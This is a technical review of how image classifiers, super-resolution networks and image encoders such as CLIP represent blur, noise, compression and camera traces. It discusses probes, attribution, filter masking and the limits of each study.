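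The dependence on fine detail returns quickly. In an earlier study, Jang and Tong began training with blurred pictures and gradually made them clearer. The networks first learned to recognise blurred objects, then lost the ability as they picked up finer detail. Yoshihara and colleagues found little lasting benefit from a similar schedule. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Avberšek and colleagues found that the gains lasted only while blurred pictures remained in the training set.

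Including blurred images in the training set also helps with other degradations. It significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 kinds of degradation in ImageNet-C, including pixel noise and JPEG compression, although Jang and Tong had added neither to the training images. Since noise obscures fine detail first, a network that relies more on coarse detail loses less of the information it uses. Training with strong blur did not help with fog, snow or reduced contrast.

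Networks that depend on fine detail can still be poor at recognising images from fine detail alone. Yoshihara and colleagues tested networks and people on pictures that contained only a narrow band of frequencies. The networks recognised fewer of them than people did, especially in the high-frequency band, and blur training did not close the gap.

The link between texture and robustness is also less settled than the hybrid pictures suggest. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites a large evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper in which several assumptions about such biases did not hold. Yoshihara and colleagues found only a slight shift towards shape after blurring half of the training pictures with σ = 4. Their milder blur may partly explain why their result differs from that of Jang and Tong, who blurred four fifths of their training pictures, with σ up to 8.

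### Do units learn to ignore blur or to represent it?

A network that recognises both sharp and blurred pictures could use the same units for both, relying on features that remain detectable after blurring. Or it could develop separate groups of units, with some responding mainly to blurred pictures.

Yoshihara and colleagues found evidence that an AlexNet trained on both sharp and blurred images uses shared features for the two. The correlation between its responses to sharp and blurred copies of an image was 0.84 in the first layer and stayed high through the later convolutional layers. Coarser first-layer filters explain only part of this. When the researchers replaced the first layer with a fixed set of filters, blur training could not change the correlation there, but it still raised the correlation in later layers.

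The fine-tuned VGG16 fits this account. Its on-off patterns for sharp and blurred copies of an example photograph differed in the early layers but nearly matched after the last pooling step. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that early receptive fields may be too small to deal with blur, or that tolerance is easier to achieve once a layer represents whole objects.

These results suggest that the network ignores blur rather than representing it, but they do not rule out a small, separate signal. A slight rise in the activation of 50 units out of several thousand would hardly change the overall correlation, but it could be enough for a linear probe to detect blur.

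Blur may be easier to decode from a network that recognizes blurred pictures poorly than from one that recognizes them well. Yoshihara and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of each layer's responses. In the deeper layers of the network trained only on sharp pictures, the blurred pictures lay apart from the sharp ones. In the network trained on both, blurred and sharp pictures were mixed together and grouped by category. A probe might use the separation in the first network to detect blur, but that separation would be a by-product of failed recognition.

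A further experiment by Yoshihara and colleagues hints that a network may use blur when it helps to predict the label. They trained AlexNet on sharp pictures of all 16 categories but on blurred pictures of only eight. The trained network identified 87% of blurred pictures from those eight categories and 5% from the others, slightly below the 6.25% expected from guessing. When only one category lacked blurred pictures in training, accuracy on blurred pictures of that category was 19%.

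Yoshihara and colleagues take this as a sign that tolerance to blur transfers only weakly to new categories. But the network may have learned a shortcut. During training, every blurred picture belonged to one of eight categories, so blur alone ruled out the other eight. Counting the network's wrong answers for blurred pictures would test this, because nearly all of them would fall within the eight blurred categories if it used the shortcut.

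### Blur as a rival explanation for a unit's label

*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, August 2026) compares hidden-layer responses to photographs and to generated pictures. The researchers trained the classifier InceptionV3 to recognise scenes and recorded the responses of the 64 units in its last hidden layer. For each of 793 photographs, they generated one picture from a list of the objects in it and another from both the list and the photograph. An automated method had given some of the units labels, such as "bathtub", and the researchers checked these labels on new pictures.

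Generated pictures tended to produce weaker responses. A generator can also soften or distort a picture, so Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the tests with compressed and blurred copies of the photographs. The first two columns of figures in the table give effect sizes from −1 to 1, where positive values mean that the original photograph tended to produce the higher result. A unit counts as strongly active if it reaches 80% of its highest response to any photograph.

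| Picture compared with the original | Number of strongly active units | Response of units whose label matches an object | Units with a lower average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from the object list | 0.20 | 0.42 | 42 of 64 |
| Generated from the list and photograph | 0.36 | 0.66 | 53 of 64 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | −0.16 | −0.07 | 12 of 64 |
| Mild blur, σ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 22 of 64 |
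| Medium blur | 0.21 | 0.21 | 37 of 64 |

Medium blur reproduced the pattern in every test, but mild blur and moderate compression did not. Moderate compression slightly increased the number of strongly active units. Sen Sarma and colleagues accept that strong degradation could confound their method, but cite the smaller p-values for generated pictures as evidence that those pictures have a larger effect.

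A p-value also depends on how many pairs differ, so effect sizes are a better comparison. Generated pictures have a clearly larger effect than medium blur for units whose label matches an object. But medium blur has about the same effect as pictures generated from the object list for the number of strongly active units. So blur alone probably does not explain all the differences, though other properties still might. The prompt for the object-list pictures included "high detail" and "sharp focus", so some of them could be sharper than the photographs they were meant to match.

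Two other tests gave positive results even for mild blur and compression, which is unsurprising given their design. Both can start with units that respond strongly to the original image and check whether the response falls for the altered copy. One test counts how many of these units stay above the threshold. That number cannot rise, so even random changes would produce an apparent loss. Choosing the units with one set of photographs and testing them on another would remove much of this bias.

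Labeling a unit by comparing two sets of pictures has the same problem. A bathtub unit that responds less to generated bathrooms could look like a detector of real photographs when it is only responding to the generated images' softer edges. Before accepting such a label, a researcher should measure the unit's tuning curves for several degradations. If every degradation lowers the response, the unit has probably lost the content it normally responds to. If the response rises only under blur, the unit might be a blur detector, or it might resemble the plastic unit in the calculation above.

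Reversing Borkar and Karam's replacement could help to separate these cases. A researcher would run the network on a sharp photograph but replace one unit's response with its response to the blurred copy. If the later layers use that unit as a signal of blur, their responses should move towards those they give to blurred pictures of many different objects. If the unit represents plastic, the main effect should be to make the network more likely to classify the photograph as something made of plastic.

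## How do super-resolution networks tell one degradation from another?

A network that repairs photographs has to sharpen blurred pictures and smooth noisy ones. It needs to tell the two apart because sharpening makes noise worse and smoothing makes blur worse. A classifier can discard information about blur, since it should give a plastic cup the same label whether the photograph is sharp or blurred.

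Super-resolution is the task of turning a small picture into a larger, more detailed one. In the simplest version, researchers shrink photographs with one fixed method and train a network to reproduce the originals. In blind super-resolution, the small picture has also suffered an unknown degradation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, write the small picture x as

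x = (x_gt ⊛ k)↓_r + n

where x_gt is the clean original and k is the blur kernel, the set of weights with which blur averages neighbouring pixels. The symbol ⊛ means applying those weights at every position, ↓_r means shrinking the picture by a factor of r, and n is random noise. The network receives only x and has to estimate x_gt without knowing k or n.

Undoing a Gaussian blur of σ = 2 pixels, ignoring the change in size, means multiplying the amplitude at 0.1 cycles per pixel by about 2.2 and the amplitude at 0.2 cycles per pixel by about 24. Applied to a sharp but noisy picture, the same correction would make the noise at 0.2 cycles per pixel about 24 times stronger. No fixed correction suits both the blurred picture and the noisy one, so the network's processing has to depend on the degradation in some way.

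Many designers give their networks one branch that estimates the degradation and another that uses the estimate to restore the picture. DASR, described in *Unsupervised Degradation Representation Learning for Blind Super-Resolution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), uses the estimate to generate some of the filters that process the picture.

Xie and colleagues replaced the two-branch networks DASR and DAN with SRResNet, a single chain of convolutional blocks that uses a similar amount of computation. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels (dB) when the mean squared error falls to a tenth. In all four comparisons, SRResNet scored within 0.06 dB of the two-branch network. A network can therefore adapt to blur and noise without a part designed to recognise them.

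### Features that group pictures by degradation

The first sign that super-resolution networks can tell degradations apart came from CinCGAN, which was trained to clean and enlarge pictures with one particular mixture of degradations. *Discovering Distinctive "Semantics" in Super-Resolution Networks* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) reports that it left pictures with other degradations almost unchanged. The network may have detected that these pictures were unfamiliar, or its filters may simply have had nothing to correct.

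Liu and colleagues trained two super-resolution networks, SRResNet and a variant called SRGAN, on photographs shrunk without added blur or noise. They tested both on three versions of the same photographs: clean, blurred with a Gaussian of random width between 2 and 4, and noisy. For each picture, they recorded a layer's activations, compressed them to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions of greatest variation), and plotted the results in two dimensions with the t-SNE algorithm.

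They scored the maps with the Calinski-Harabasz index:

CHI = (B / W) × (N − K) / (K − 1)

N is the number of points and K is the number of groups. W is the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its group. B is the sum of the squared distances from each group's centre to the overall centre, with each distance counted once for every point in the group. With 300 points in three groups, a score of 614 means that B is about four times W.

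The networks have 16 blocks, and the table gives the average score over five runs of t-SNE.

| Network | First layer | Block 4 | Block 8 | Block 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRResNet, no global residual | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 3.55 |
| SRResNet, global residual | 0.00 | 0.11 | 38.21 | 613.77 |
| SRGAN, no global residual | 0.00 | 0.01 | 34.00 | 234.43 |
| SRGAN, global residual | 0.00 | 0.03 | 35.68 | 626.46 |

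Random positions would score about 1. The much lower scores in the first layer suggest that the three versions of each photograph lie close together there, so the centres of the three groups almost coincide. This would mean that the early maps are organised by content. By the last block, the maps in three of the four networks are organised mainly by degradation.

A global residual is a shortcut that enlarges the input by simple interpolation and adds it to the network's output, so the layers only have to compute the missing detail. Liu and colleagues infer that this removes much of the picture's content from the features and leaves the degradation more prominent. The feature maps they show from networks with the shortcut contain less of the objects' shapes than those from networks without it, which fits this account.

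SRGAN differs from SRResNet in its training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the enlarged pictures from real photographs, and SRGAN learns to fool it. Liu and colleagues credit this adversarial training for SRGAN's separation of degradations without the shortcut. But SRGAN was also trained with a perceptual loss, which compares pictures by their features in a pretrained network rather than pixel by pixel, so either change could be responsible.

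The separation develops during training, so it does not come only from differences between the inputs. In SRResNet with the shortcut, the score rose from 0.00 before training to 592 as the network improved at its task. Depth also matters, since a three-layer network showed no clear separation, while a 13-layer version of the same design scored 168.

The strength of a degradation is harder to read from the features than its type. Comparing noise levels of 10 and 30 gave a score of 42 in SRResNet and 831 in SRGAN, both with the shortcut. For levels of 10 and 20, the scores fell to 0.6 and 79. Comparing blur widths of 1 and 4 gave only 53 and 35.

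For comparison, Liu and colleagues added blur and noise to the test pictures of the classifier ResNet18. Its deep features still grouped by object category, whereas those of the super-resolution networks grouped by degradation. The difference persisted when both tasks used the same main architecture with different final layers, so it seems to come from the task. It isn't absolute, since Yoshihara and colleagues' maps of an AlexNet trained only on sharp pictures show blurred pictures lying apart in the deeper layers.

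### What a two-dimensional map can and cannot show

The t-SNE algorithm is designed to keep points together if they were close in the original space. It does not use the labels, so a clean split between blurred and noisy pictures is good evidence that the features differ by degradation. The size of the gaps is much less informative, because t-SNE does not preserve long distances faithfully and its result depends on its settings and random starting point. Liu and colleagues kept the settings fixed and reported the variation between runs.

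Their score is also computed on the map, not on the original features. For object categories in a deep layer of ResNet18, the index was 1,689 on the t-SNE map but 730 when principal component analysis alone reduced the same features to two dimensions.

The absence of groups in a map is weaker evidence than their presence, because SRResNet without the shortcut might still encode the type of degradation in directions that account for little of the total variation. A linear probe might find it there. Liu and colleagues trained such a probe on SRGAN. They reduced its features to 120 numbers per picture and fitted a linear classifier to a standard collection with five kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and JPEG compression. The classifier identified the distortion correctly in 96% of cases, compared with 89% for BRISQUE, a hand-designed set of features for measuring image quality.

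So the type of degradation can be decoded from a network trained without blurred or noisy pictures. But training only on clean pictures doesn't reward a network for using that information, and networks trained on degraded pictures as well separate the degradations less. The features of RRDBNet, another super-resolution network, scored 322 for separation when it was trained only on clean pictures, and 14 when it was also trained on blurred and noisy ones.

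Liu and colleagues interpret a lower score as a sign that a network can handle more kinds of image, and suggest using the score as a rough measure of that ability. This interpretation is reasonable, but it changes what the groups mean. A network that has learned to remove noise may have done so by the mapped layer, while the noise is still present at that layer in a network that hasn't. The strong separation in networks trained on clean images may therefore be a by-product of unfamiliar input, as it probably was in Yoshihara and colleagues' classifier.

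### Tracing deblurring to individual filters

Xie and colleagues studied which weights let super-resolution networks remove blur and noise. They compared two versions of one network. The baseline learns only to enlarge cleanly shrunk pictures, and it reproduces any blur or noise in its input. The target starts from the baseline's weights and trains further on pictures with blur (σ = 2) and noise (level 0.1), each added with a probability of one half.

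Because the target grew out of the baseline, their weights are close, and any new ability must come from the differences. The problem is to divide the credit. Let θ̄ be the baseline's weights, θ the target's, and L(θ, x) the squared difference between the network's output for x and the clean original, added up over the pixels. The method moves from the target to the baseline in N = 100 equal steps along a straight line, γ(α) = αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ, where α runs from 0 to 1. At each step it calculates how a small change in weight i would alter the error. The attribution of weight i for picture x is

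A_i(x) ≈ (θ̄_i − θ_i) × (1/N) × Σ_k ∂L(γ(k/N), x) / ∂γ_i

where k runs from 1 to N, and ∂L/∂γ_i is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. (The article prints the difference between the weights the other way round, but only the size of A_i matters in the next step.) Added up over all the weights, the attributions equal the total rise in error from the target to the baseline.

A hypothetical network with one weight, w, shows why the method needs the whole path. Suppose the error is (w − 3)², the baseline has w = 1 and the target has w = 3. The slope at the target is 0, which would suggest that the weight does not matter. Along the path from the target to the baseline, the slope changes evenly from 0 to −4, so its average is −2. Multiplying this average by the change in the weight, 1 − 3, gives 4, which is the difference in error between the two networks. A weight that changed from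 1 to 6 without affecting the output would score 0, even though it changed more.

Many weights help with every degradation, so Xie and colleagues subtract. For blur, the score is

S_i = (1/|X|) × Σ_x ( |A_i(x_blur)| − |A_i(x_noise)| )

where X is a collection of photographs, |X| is the number of photographs in it, and x_blur and x_noise are degraded copies of the same one. A weight with attributions of 5 for blur and 5 for noise scores 0, while one with 3 and 0.5 scores 2.5 and ranks higher. Averaging over the collection reduces the influence of what the photographs show.

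The method ranks filters. Xie and colleagues use "filter" to mean the small square of weights that connects one earlier channel to one later channel, so a unit that receives input from 64 channels has 64 filters.

### Masking one per cent of the filters

To test the ranking, Xie and colleagues replaced the top filters with the baseline's filters from the same positions, which they call masking. This is gentler than setting the filters to zero, which they say causes severe artefacts.

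Masking the 1% of filters selected for deblurring stopped SRResNet from removing blur but not noise, and masking the 1% selected for denoising did the reverse. The table shows how much masking 1% of the filters changed the output, measured as the mean squared difference in local brightness changes, multiplied by 1,000. The *Supplementary File for Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* provides the figures for the nine-layer network, a plain chain of convolutions.

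| Network and input | Filter attribution | Attribution along a path of inputs | Largest change in weight | Random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRResNet, blurred | 6.68 | 4.31 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SRResNet, noisy | 6.62 | 4.22 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Nine layers, blurred | 6.42 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Nine layers, noisy | 1.78 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

In SRResNet, the method that comes closest to filter attribution is an older one that varies the input instead of the weights. In the nine-layer network, picking the filters that changed most during training works slightly better than that older method, but both are much less effective than filter attribution. Masking a random 1% of filters has little effect. For blur in SRResNet, raising the share of masked filters from 1% to 5% increases the effect only from 6.68 to 7.53, so the first 1% accounts for most of it. For noise, the effect grows from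 6.62 to 16.28, which suggests that denoising depends on more filters.

Part of the clear separation comes from the subtraction, which selects filters that matter to one degradation and not the other. When Xie and colleagues left it out, masking the top 1% of filters for deblurring could also remove the network's ability to denoise. The experiment therefore shows that specialised filters exist and that masking them is enough to remove one ability, but not that the network consists of two separate systems.

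Xie and colleagues also reversed the test by starting from the baseline and retraining only 1% of the filters, in locations the method had chosen. On blurred pictures this reached 28.05 dB, compared with 27.03 dB for random locations and 29.20 dB for retraining every filter. On noisy pictures the chosen locations reached 25.79 dB and random ones 25.53 dB. They conclude that the filters' locations matter for both tasks, but the evidence for denoising is weak. When the locations chosen for denoising were retrained to remove blur instead, they beat random ones by 0.42 dB, more than their 0.27 dB advantage on denoising.

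Most of the deblurring filters are in the later part of SRResNet, while the denoising filters are spread fairly evenly. This is possibly because removing blur requires a wide receptive field, which only later layers have.

Moving the chosen filters from their baseline values toward their target values smoothly changes the strength of the restoration effect. The supplementary file shows this for both tasks.

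### Predicting an image's degradation from its filters

Xie and colleagues also used the filters to identify what is wrong with a picture. They calculate the attributions for that one picture, list its top filters, and compare the list with the one for each degradation:

OS(x, D) = (number of filters on both lists) / (number on the picture's list)

Suppose the blur list is A, B, C, D and E, the noise list is F, G, H, I and J, and a new picture's top five are A, B, C, F and K. The picture's overlap score is 3/5 = 0.6 for blur and 1/5 = 0.2 for noise. Xie and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.5 for blur and 0.6 for noise, so they would classify this picture as blurred and not noisy.

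They found the filters using one collection of photographs, set the thresholds with a second and tested on a third. The accuracy was 96% for blur and 98% for noise. They conclude that the network predicts the degradation implicitly, without labels.

The procedure uses the clean original, which the network doesn't have. Each attribution depends on the error L, which compares the output with that original, and anyone who has the original can easily tell whether the other copy is blurred. The high accuracy confirms that blurred and noisy pictures depend on different weights, but it does not show that the network's activations encode the type of degradation. A linear probe on those activations would test that, since it needs no clean original once trained. The task was also easy because it used only one strength of blur and one of noise.

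### Does a filter that is needed to remove blur also detect it?

Masking can remove deblurring in at least two ways. It can disable the part that recognises blur, or the part that adds the missing detail.

In a simplified network, a sharp picture has fine detail of strength 4, and a blurred copy has 1. Unit E computes a sharpening signal of 3 from an object's outline, whether or not the picture is blurred. Unit G outputs 1 for blurred pictures and 0 for sharp ones. The network's output is

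detail + G × E

which gives 4 + 0 × 3 = 4 for the sharp picture and 1 + 1 × 3 = 4 for the blurred one. If masking resets either unit to 0, the blurred picture stays at 1. Attribution would credit both, but only G detects blur, and E responds identically to the two pictures.

The network may have no unit that signals noise. It could remove noise by setting every weak response to fine detail to zero and keeping the strong ones. This rule is the same for every picture, but it cleans noisy pictures and barely changes sharp ones.

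For blur, at least, training required the network to treat blurred and sharp pictures differently. About a quarter of the pictures had neither blur nor noise, so a network that sharpened everything by the same amount would have damaged them. Some part of the computation therefore has to vary with blur, but it could be a single unit, a local comparison at each edge or a slight shift across many units.

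Tuning curves for the units that receive input from the deblurring filters would help to distinguish these possibilities. A unit like G would respond more strongly as blur increased, whatever the photograph showed, while a unit like E would respond to the outlines in the photograph.

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) tests selectivity and importance in the same network, SARMAE, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden patches of radar images. Speckle is a grainy noise that multiplies the brightness of each pixel instead of adding to it. Singh and Krishna found 38 units that respond selectively to speckle, and nearly all of them follow its lopsided distribution of pixel values. When parts of the picture were hidden, 36 of the 38 remained selective.

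Singh and Krishna then ran the network on a speckled scene and replaced the responses of chosen units with their responses to the clean scene. They measured how much of the correlation with the true scene this recovered. Replacing the responses of the 36 selective units recovered −2.5%, so the result got slightly worse. A different set of 64 units, chosen by attribution from a single early layer, recovered 44.1%. Even when the selective units kept their responses to the speckled scene, 96.5% of that gain remained.

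The 64 useful units carry information about the scene. Replacing their responses with clean responses from a different scene made the reconstruction worse, and so did replacing them with averages on clean input. They are like E in the simplified network, and attribution found them because the output depends on them.

The result for the 36 selective units is less conclusive than it looks. As with Borkar and Karam's filter replacements, giving a useful detector its clean response should make the output worse. The output did get slightly worse, but the change was −2.5%, with an interval from −4.9% to −0.1% that barely excludes zero. The experiment also used speckle rather than blur, and SARMAE isn't a super-resolution network. It therefore shows that a unit can be necessary without detecting a degradation, but not that this is true of Xie and colleagues' filters.

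### Later work on restoration transformers

Xie and colleagues left newer architectures for others to test. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of attribution to networks that learn restoration tasks in sequence. Its masking test, apparently on the transformer HINT, covers haze, snow and low light. Its baseline is a network trained to reproduce its input.

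Resetting the 2% to 3% of filters chosen for a task removed nearly all of the network's improvement on that task. The network then returned hazy pictures almost unchanged. The table compares the loss in quality from resetting 1% of the filters.

| Task | Chosen filters reset | Random filters reset |
|---|---|---|
| Removing haze | 11.4 dB | 8.7 dB |
| Removing snow | 7.7 dB | 4.1 dB |
| Brightening dark pictures | 7.1 dB | 2.2 dB |

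Changing random filters reduces performance far more here than in SRResNet, so the contrast between chosen and random filters is weaker, especially for haze. The contrast is clearer when only 0.1% of the filters change, with haze losses of 4.4 dB for the chosen filters and 0.6 dB for random ones. Feng and colleagues' method trains only the chosen filters for a new task. If the tested networks were trained this way, resetting those filters would remove the ability to do that task almost by design.

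Feng and colleagues also caution that different tasks may share filters, since resetting the filters chosen for one task can harm performance on another. Their experiment supports the claim that a few filters are necessary for a task, but not the clear separation between tasks that Xie and colleagues found for blur and noise. *RAM++*, a 2025 method for networks that handle several degradations, uses attribution on whole layers to choose which to fine-tune, so it provides little evidence about individual filters.

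Feng and colleagues choose the set of filters for a new picture in a separate step, by running the picture through the encoder of a network trained only to remove rain, averaging the encoder's features over all positions, and comparing the result with the typical features for each task. This picks the right task for 97.1% of pictures on average. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a restoration network's features reveal degradations it never learned to remove. However, Feng and colleagues' rainy, hazy, snowy and dark pictures came from four different collections, so the features could instead reflect differences between the collections. Adding all four degradations to the same photographs would show whether they do.

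Other networks store an explicit code for the degradation and use it to guide restoration. *BiDeMem* (2026) points out that better pictures do not prove that such a code describes the degradation. The code may only give the network extra capacity, apply the same correction to every picture, or exploit a quirk of the training data. An experimenter could test this by giving the network a blurred picture with the code from a noisy one. If the code represents the degradation, the network should smooth the picture instead of sharpening it.

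## Do current image encoders record quality and processing, and in single units?

Unlike a restoration network, an image encoder is not trained specifically to respond to flaws in a picture. CLIP learned from captioned photographs to give each photograph a vector, or list of numbers, close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Few captions mention a compression setting, so there is no obvious reason for CLIP's vectors to record one.

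Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that many encoders record such settings anyway. They tested 47 encoders without changing their weights. Twenty-four had learned from captions, including versions of CLIP and the similar encoder SigLIP, and 11 from category labels. The other 12, including DINOv2, are self-supervised, meaning they learned by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, without captions or labels. The newest encoder, SigLIP 2, dates from 2025.

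### Identifying the processing from the vector

Ramos and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by species. They processed each training photograph with one randomly chosen setting, such as one of six JPEG settings, and trained a linear probe to identify the setting from the encoder's final vector. In the test, every photograph appeared in every version, so the probe could not use the photograph's subject to identify the setting.

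| Processing | Versions | Chance | Best caption-trained encoders on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, with full or reduced colour detail | 17% | Over 80% |
| Sharpening | None, moderate or strong | 33% | Over 80% |
| Resizing | Half, original or double size | 33% | Over 80% |
| Interpolation | Four methods of calculating new pixels | 25% | Well above chance |

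A ConvNeXt (a convolutional design from 2022) trained on captions did best in all four tests. Several ConvNeXts trained on category labels also did well, while the self-supervised encoders generally had the lowest scores.

The JPEG settings are mild, with quality levels far above the one at which Dodge and Karam saw accuracy begin to fall. Each of the six versions combines a quality level with a way of storing colour. A probe that scores above 80% must identify both, because identifying only the quality level would give at most 50% and identifying only the colour storage at most 33%.

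Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a picture I and a blurred copy of it:

sharp(I) = αI + (1 − α) blur(I)

The tests used α values of 1, 2 and 4, where 1 leaves the image unchanged. Sharpening mainly changes fine detail. If the blur is Gaussian with σ = 1 pixel, α = 2 raises the amplitude at 0.25 cycles per pixel to 171% of the original, but the amplitude at 0.05 cycles per pixel to only 105%.

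The resizing test comes close to testing resolution at a constant input size, because each encoder's software resizes the picture again before the network receives it. If the encoder's input is 224 pixels high, halving a 375-pixel-high photograph leaves 188 pixels, which the software then enlarges, so some detail is missing. Doubling the photograph adds no detail, and the software shrinks it again. A probe that detected only the missing detail would recognise every halved picture but guess between the original and the doubled version, scoring 67%. The best encoders exceeded 80%, so their vectors must also contain subtler traces of resizing.

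### Camera traces at the edge of a photograph

Cameras leave traces too, such as noise from the sensor or sharpening by the camera's software. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, with the camera information stored in each file. They trained probes for eight properties, including the manufacturer, the aperture, the ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light) and whether the camera was a smartphone. No photographer appeared in both the training and test sets.

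Subject matter is harder to rule out here, because each Flickr photograph exists in only one version. If people mostly photograph birds with long lenses, a probe could identify the lens by recognising birds. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the middle 90% of every picture, leaving only a thin frame. With this mask, the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet categories fell nearly to chance, but most caption-trained encoders still distinguished smartphone photos from those taken with other cameras with over 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

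In a later revision, the team resized and cropped pictures in the same way for all the encoders, then applied a 95% mask. The gaps between the three kinds of encoder narrowed, and self-supervised encoders did best on some properties. When identifying the camera's manufacturer from nine options, where chance is 11%, all the caption-trained encoders exceeded 20% accuracy and some exceeded 30%. Camera traces were therefore still detectable under the stricter test, but the ranking of the encoders is less certain than it first appeared.

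The frame could still contain useful content, such as a strip of sky. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* reports in its supplement that accuracy rose when more of the picture was visible and suggests that content and camera properties are correlated.

The supplement also describes a test on ImageNet photographs that other researchers had recaptured under controlled camera settings. Probes identified the ISO speed, aperture and shutter speed from the vectors of all three kinds of encoder, with accuracy well above chance. A high ISO speed usually makes a picture noisier, so this may be evidence that the vectors record noise. However, changing any of these settings can also change the brightness, which the probes may have used instead.

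### When compression outweighs content

A trace of processing in the vector can affect which tasks an encoder is useful for. Many programs classify a picture by finding the labeled pictures with the most similar vectors and taking their most common label. If similar compression also makes vectors similar, the nearest pictures may show a different subject.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a finch has a similarity of 0.50 to photographs of other finches and 0.40 to photographs of sparrows, and that matching compression adds 0.15 to either score.

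| Compression of the known pictures | Similarity to finches | Similarity to sparrows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match the new photograph | 0.65 | 0.55 | Finch |
| None match it | 0.50 | 0.40 | Finch |
| Only the finches match it | 0.65 | 0.40 | Finch |
| Only the sparrows match it | 0.50 | 0.55 | Sparrow |

Standard robustness tests compare the first two rows. They would find no problem here, because a mismatch with every known picture lowers all similarities equally. The error appears only when compression differs between the categories.

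Ramos and colleagues tested all four arrangements, and a fifth in which each known picture had a random setting. They built a separate set of known pictures for each test photograph, and used the ten nearest pictures on ImageNet but only the nearest one on iNaturalist. Accuracy changed significantly for some encoders when processing agreed or conflicted with the category. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had little effect. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least. When no setting matched, or the settings were random, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline.

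The effect can be large for an individual picture. In an example from a caption-trained ConvNeXt, four of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph were in the same category as the photograph when all the pictures shared one JPEG setting. The count rose to eight when only pictures in that category shared the photograph's setting, and fell to two when only pictures in other categories shared it. The example comes from one of the most affected encoders, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Ramos and colleagues show the average effects in charts but don't list the values.

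Another test measured the camera's influence using PairCams, a collection of 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph of a pair, the encoder had to rank the other above all the distractors.

All the encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query. Some that were nearly perfect with distractors from the other type fell below 85% accuracy. Many still found the right picture more than 85% of the time, so Ramos and colleagues overstate the result when they write that encoders "consistently fail" in this situation. Still, the pairs rule out differences in subject matter, so this test is better evidence of a camera effect than the Flickr photographs.

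These experiments show that processing affects the answers people get from an encoder's vectors, and a trace that pulls finches towards sparrows interferes with those answers. The experiments don't show that the encoder uses information about processing for anything, such as compensating for heavy compression.

### Does weak augmentation explain the traces?

Self-supervised encoders rely heavily on augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring them. Training an encoder to give a sharp photograph and a blurred copy similar vectors rewards it for discarding the difference. Caption-trained encoders are usually trained with much milder augmentation, and Ramos and colleagues propose this as the main reason why these encoders' vectors keep more traces of processing.

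Comparing the 47 encoders cannot settle the question, because they also differ in size, design and training data. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* therefore reports a retraining experiment in its supplement. The researchers trained a CLIP-style transformer on YFCC15M, a collection of captioned photographs, with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. They did this once from scratch and once starting from an encoder already trained on a larger collection.

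Augmentation greatly reduced both the probes' accuracy on processing and the influence of processing on classification. It also weakened camera traces, but less consistently. This is good evidence that augmentation can remove traces of processing, since the data and design stayed the same.

The JPEG traces weakened too, even though the added changes didn't include JPEG compression. Blur may be responsible, because much of what mild compression alters is fine detail. Jang and Tong found that training with blur shifts a classifier's units towards coarse detail, and a similar shift here would leave the vector with less information about compression. However, the experiment applied all three changes together, so it doesn't show which of them weakened the traces.

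SigLIP does not fit the explanation, because it was trained without heavy augmentation yet records less information about processing such as JPEG compression than other caption-trained encoders do. Something else, perhaps the training data or objective, must also affect how much an encoder retains. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not definitively identified the source.

They also suggest that the same traces may help detectors identify generated images from CLIP's vectors. If so, such a detector could be responding partly to processing, much as blur could explain some of the differences in InceptionV3 between real and generated images.

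### Scoring quality with a direction in CLIP's vectors

Judging how good a picture looks is a different task from identifying which of six JPEG settings was used. *DDR* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP to judge picture quality without training it on human ratings. DDR, or deep degradation response, measures how far a picture's vector moves when the picture is degraded.

The idea is that degrading a good picture changes it more than degrading a poor one. A Gaussian blur of σ = 2 pixels leaves about 4% of the amplitude at 0.2 cycles per pixel. A further blur of σ = 1 pixel removes 55% of what remains, which is only about 2% of the original amplitude. The same σ = 1 blur removes 55% of the original amplitude from a sharp picture. If added blur barely changes a picture's vector, the picture was therefore probably blurred already.

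In one version, Wu and colleagues added blur to the pictures. On the blurred photographs in LIVE, a collection with human quality ratings, the response had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the ratings. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the pictures in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) The best of six other methods reached 0.956. But the result depends on adding the right amount of blur, so the standard version changes CLIP's vector instead of the picture.

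The standard version starts with two phrases, such as "A blurry photo with low-quality" and "A sharp photo with high-quality". CLIP turns each phrase into a vector, and subtracting the sharp one from the blurry one gives a direction T. Wu and colleagues rescale T so that its numbers have the same mean and spread as those in the picture's vector F. They add the result, T̂, to F and measure the change:

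DDR = 1 − cos(F, F + T̂)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

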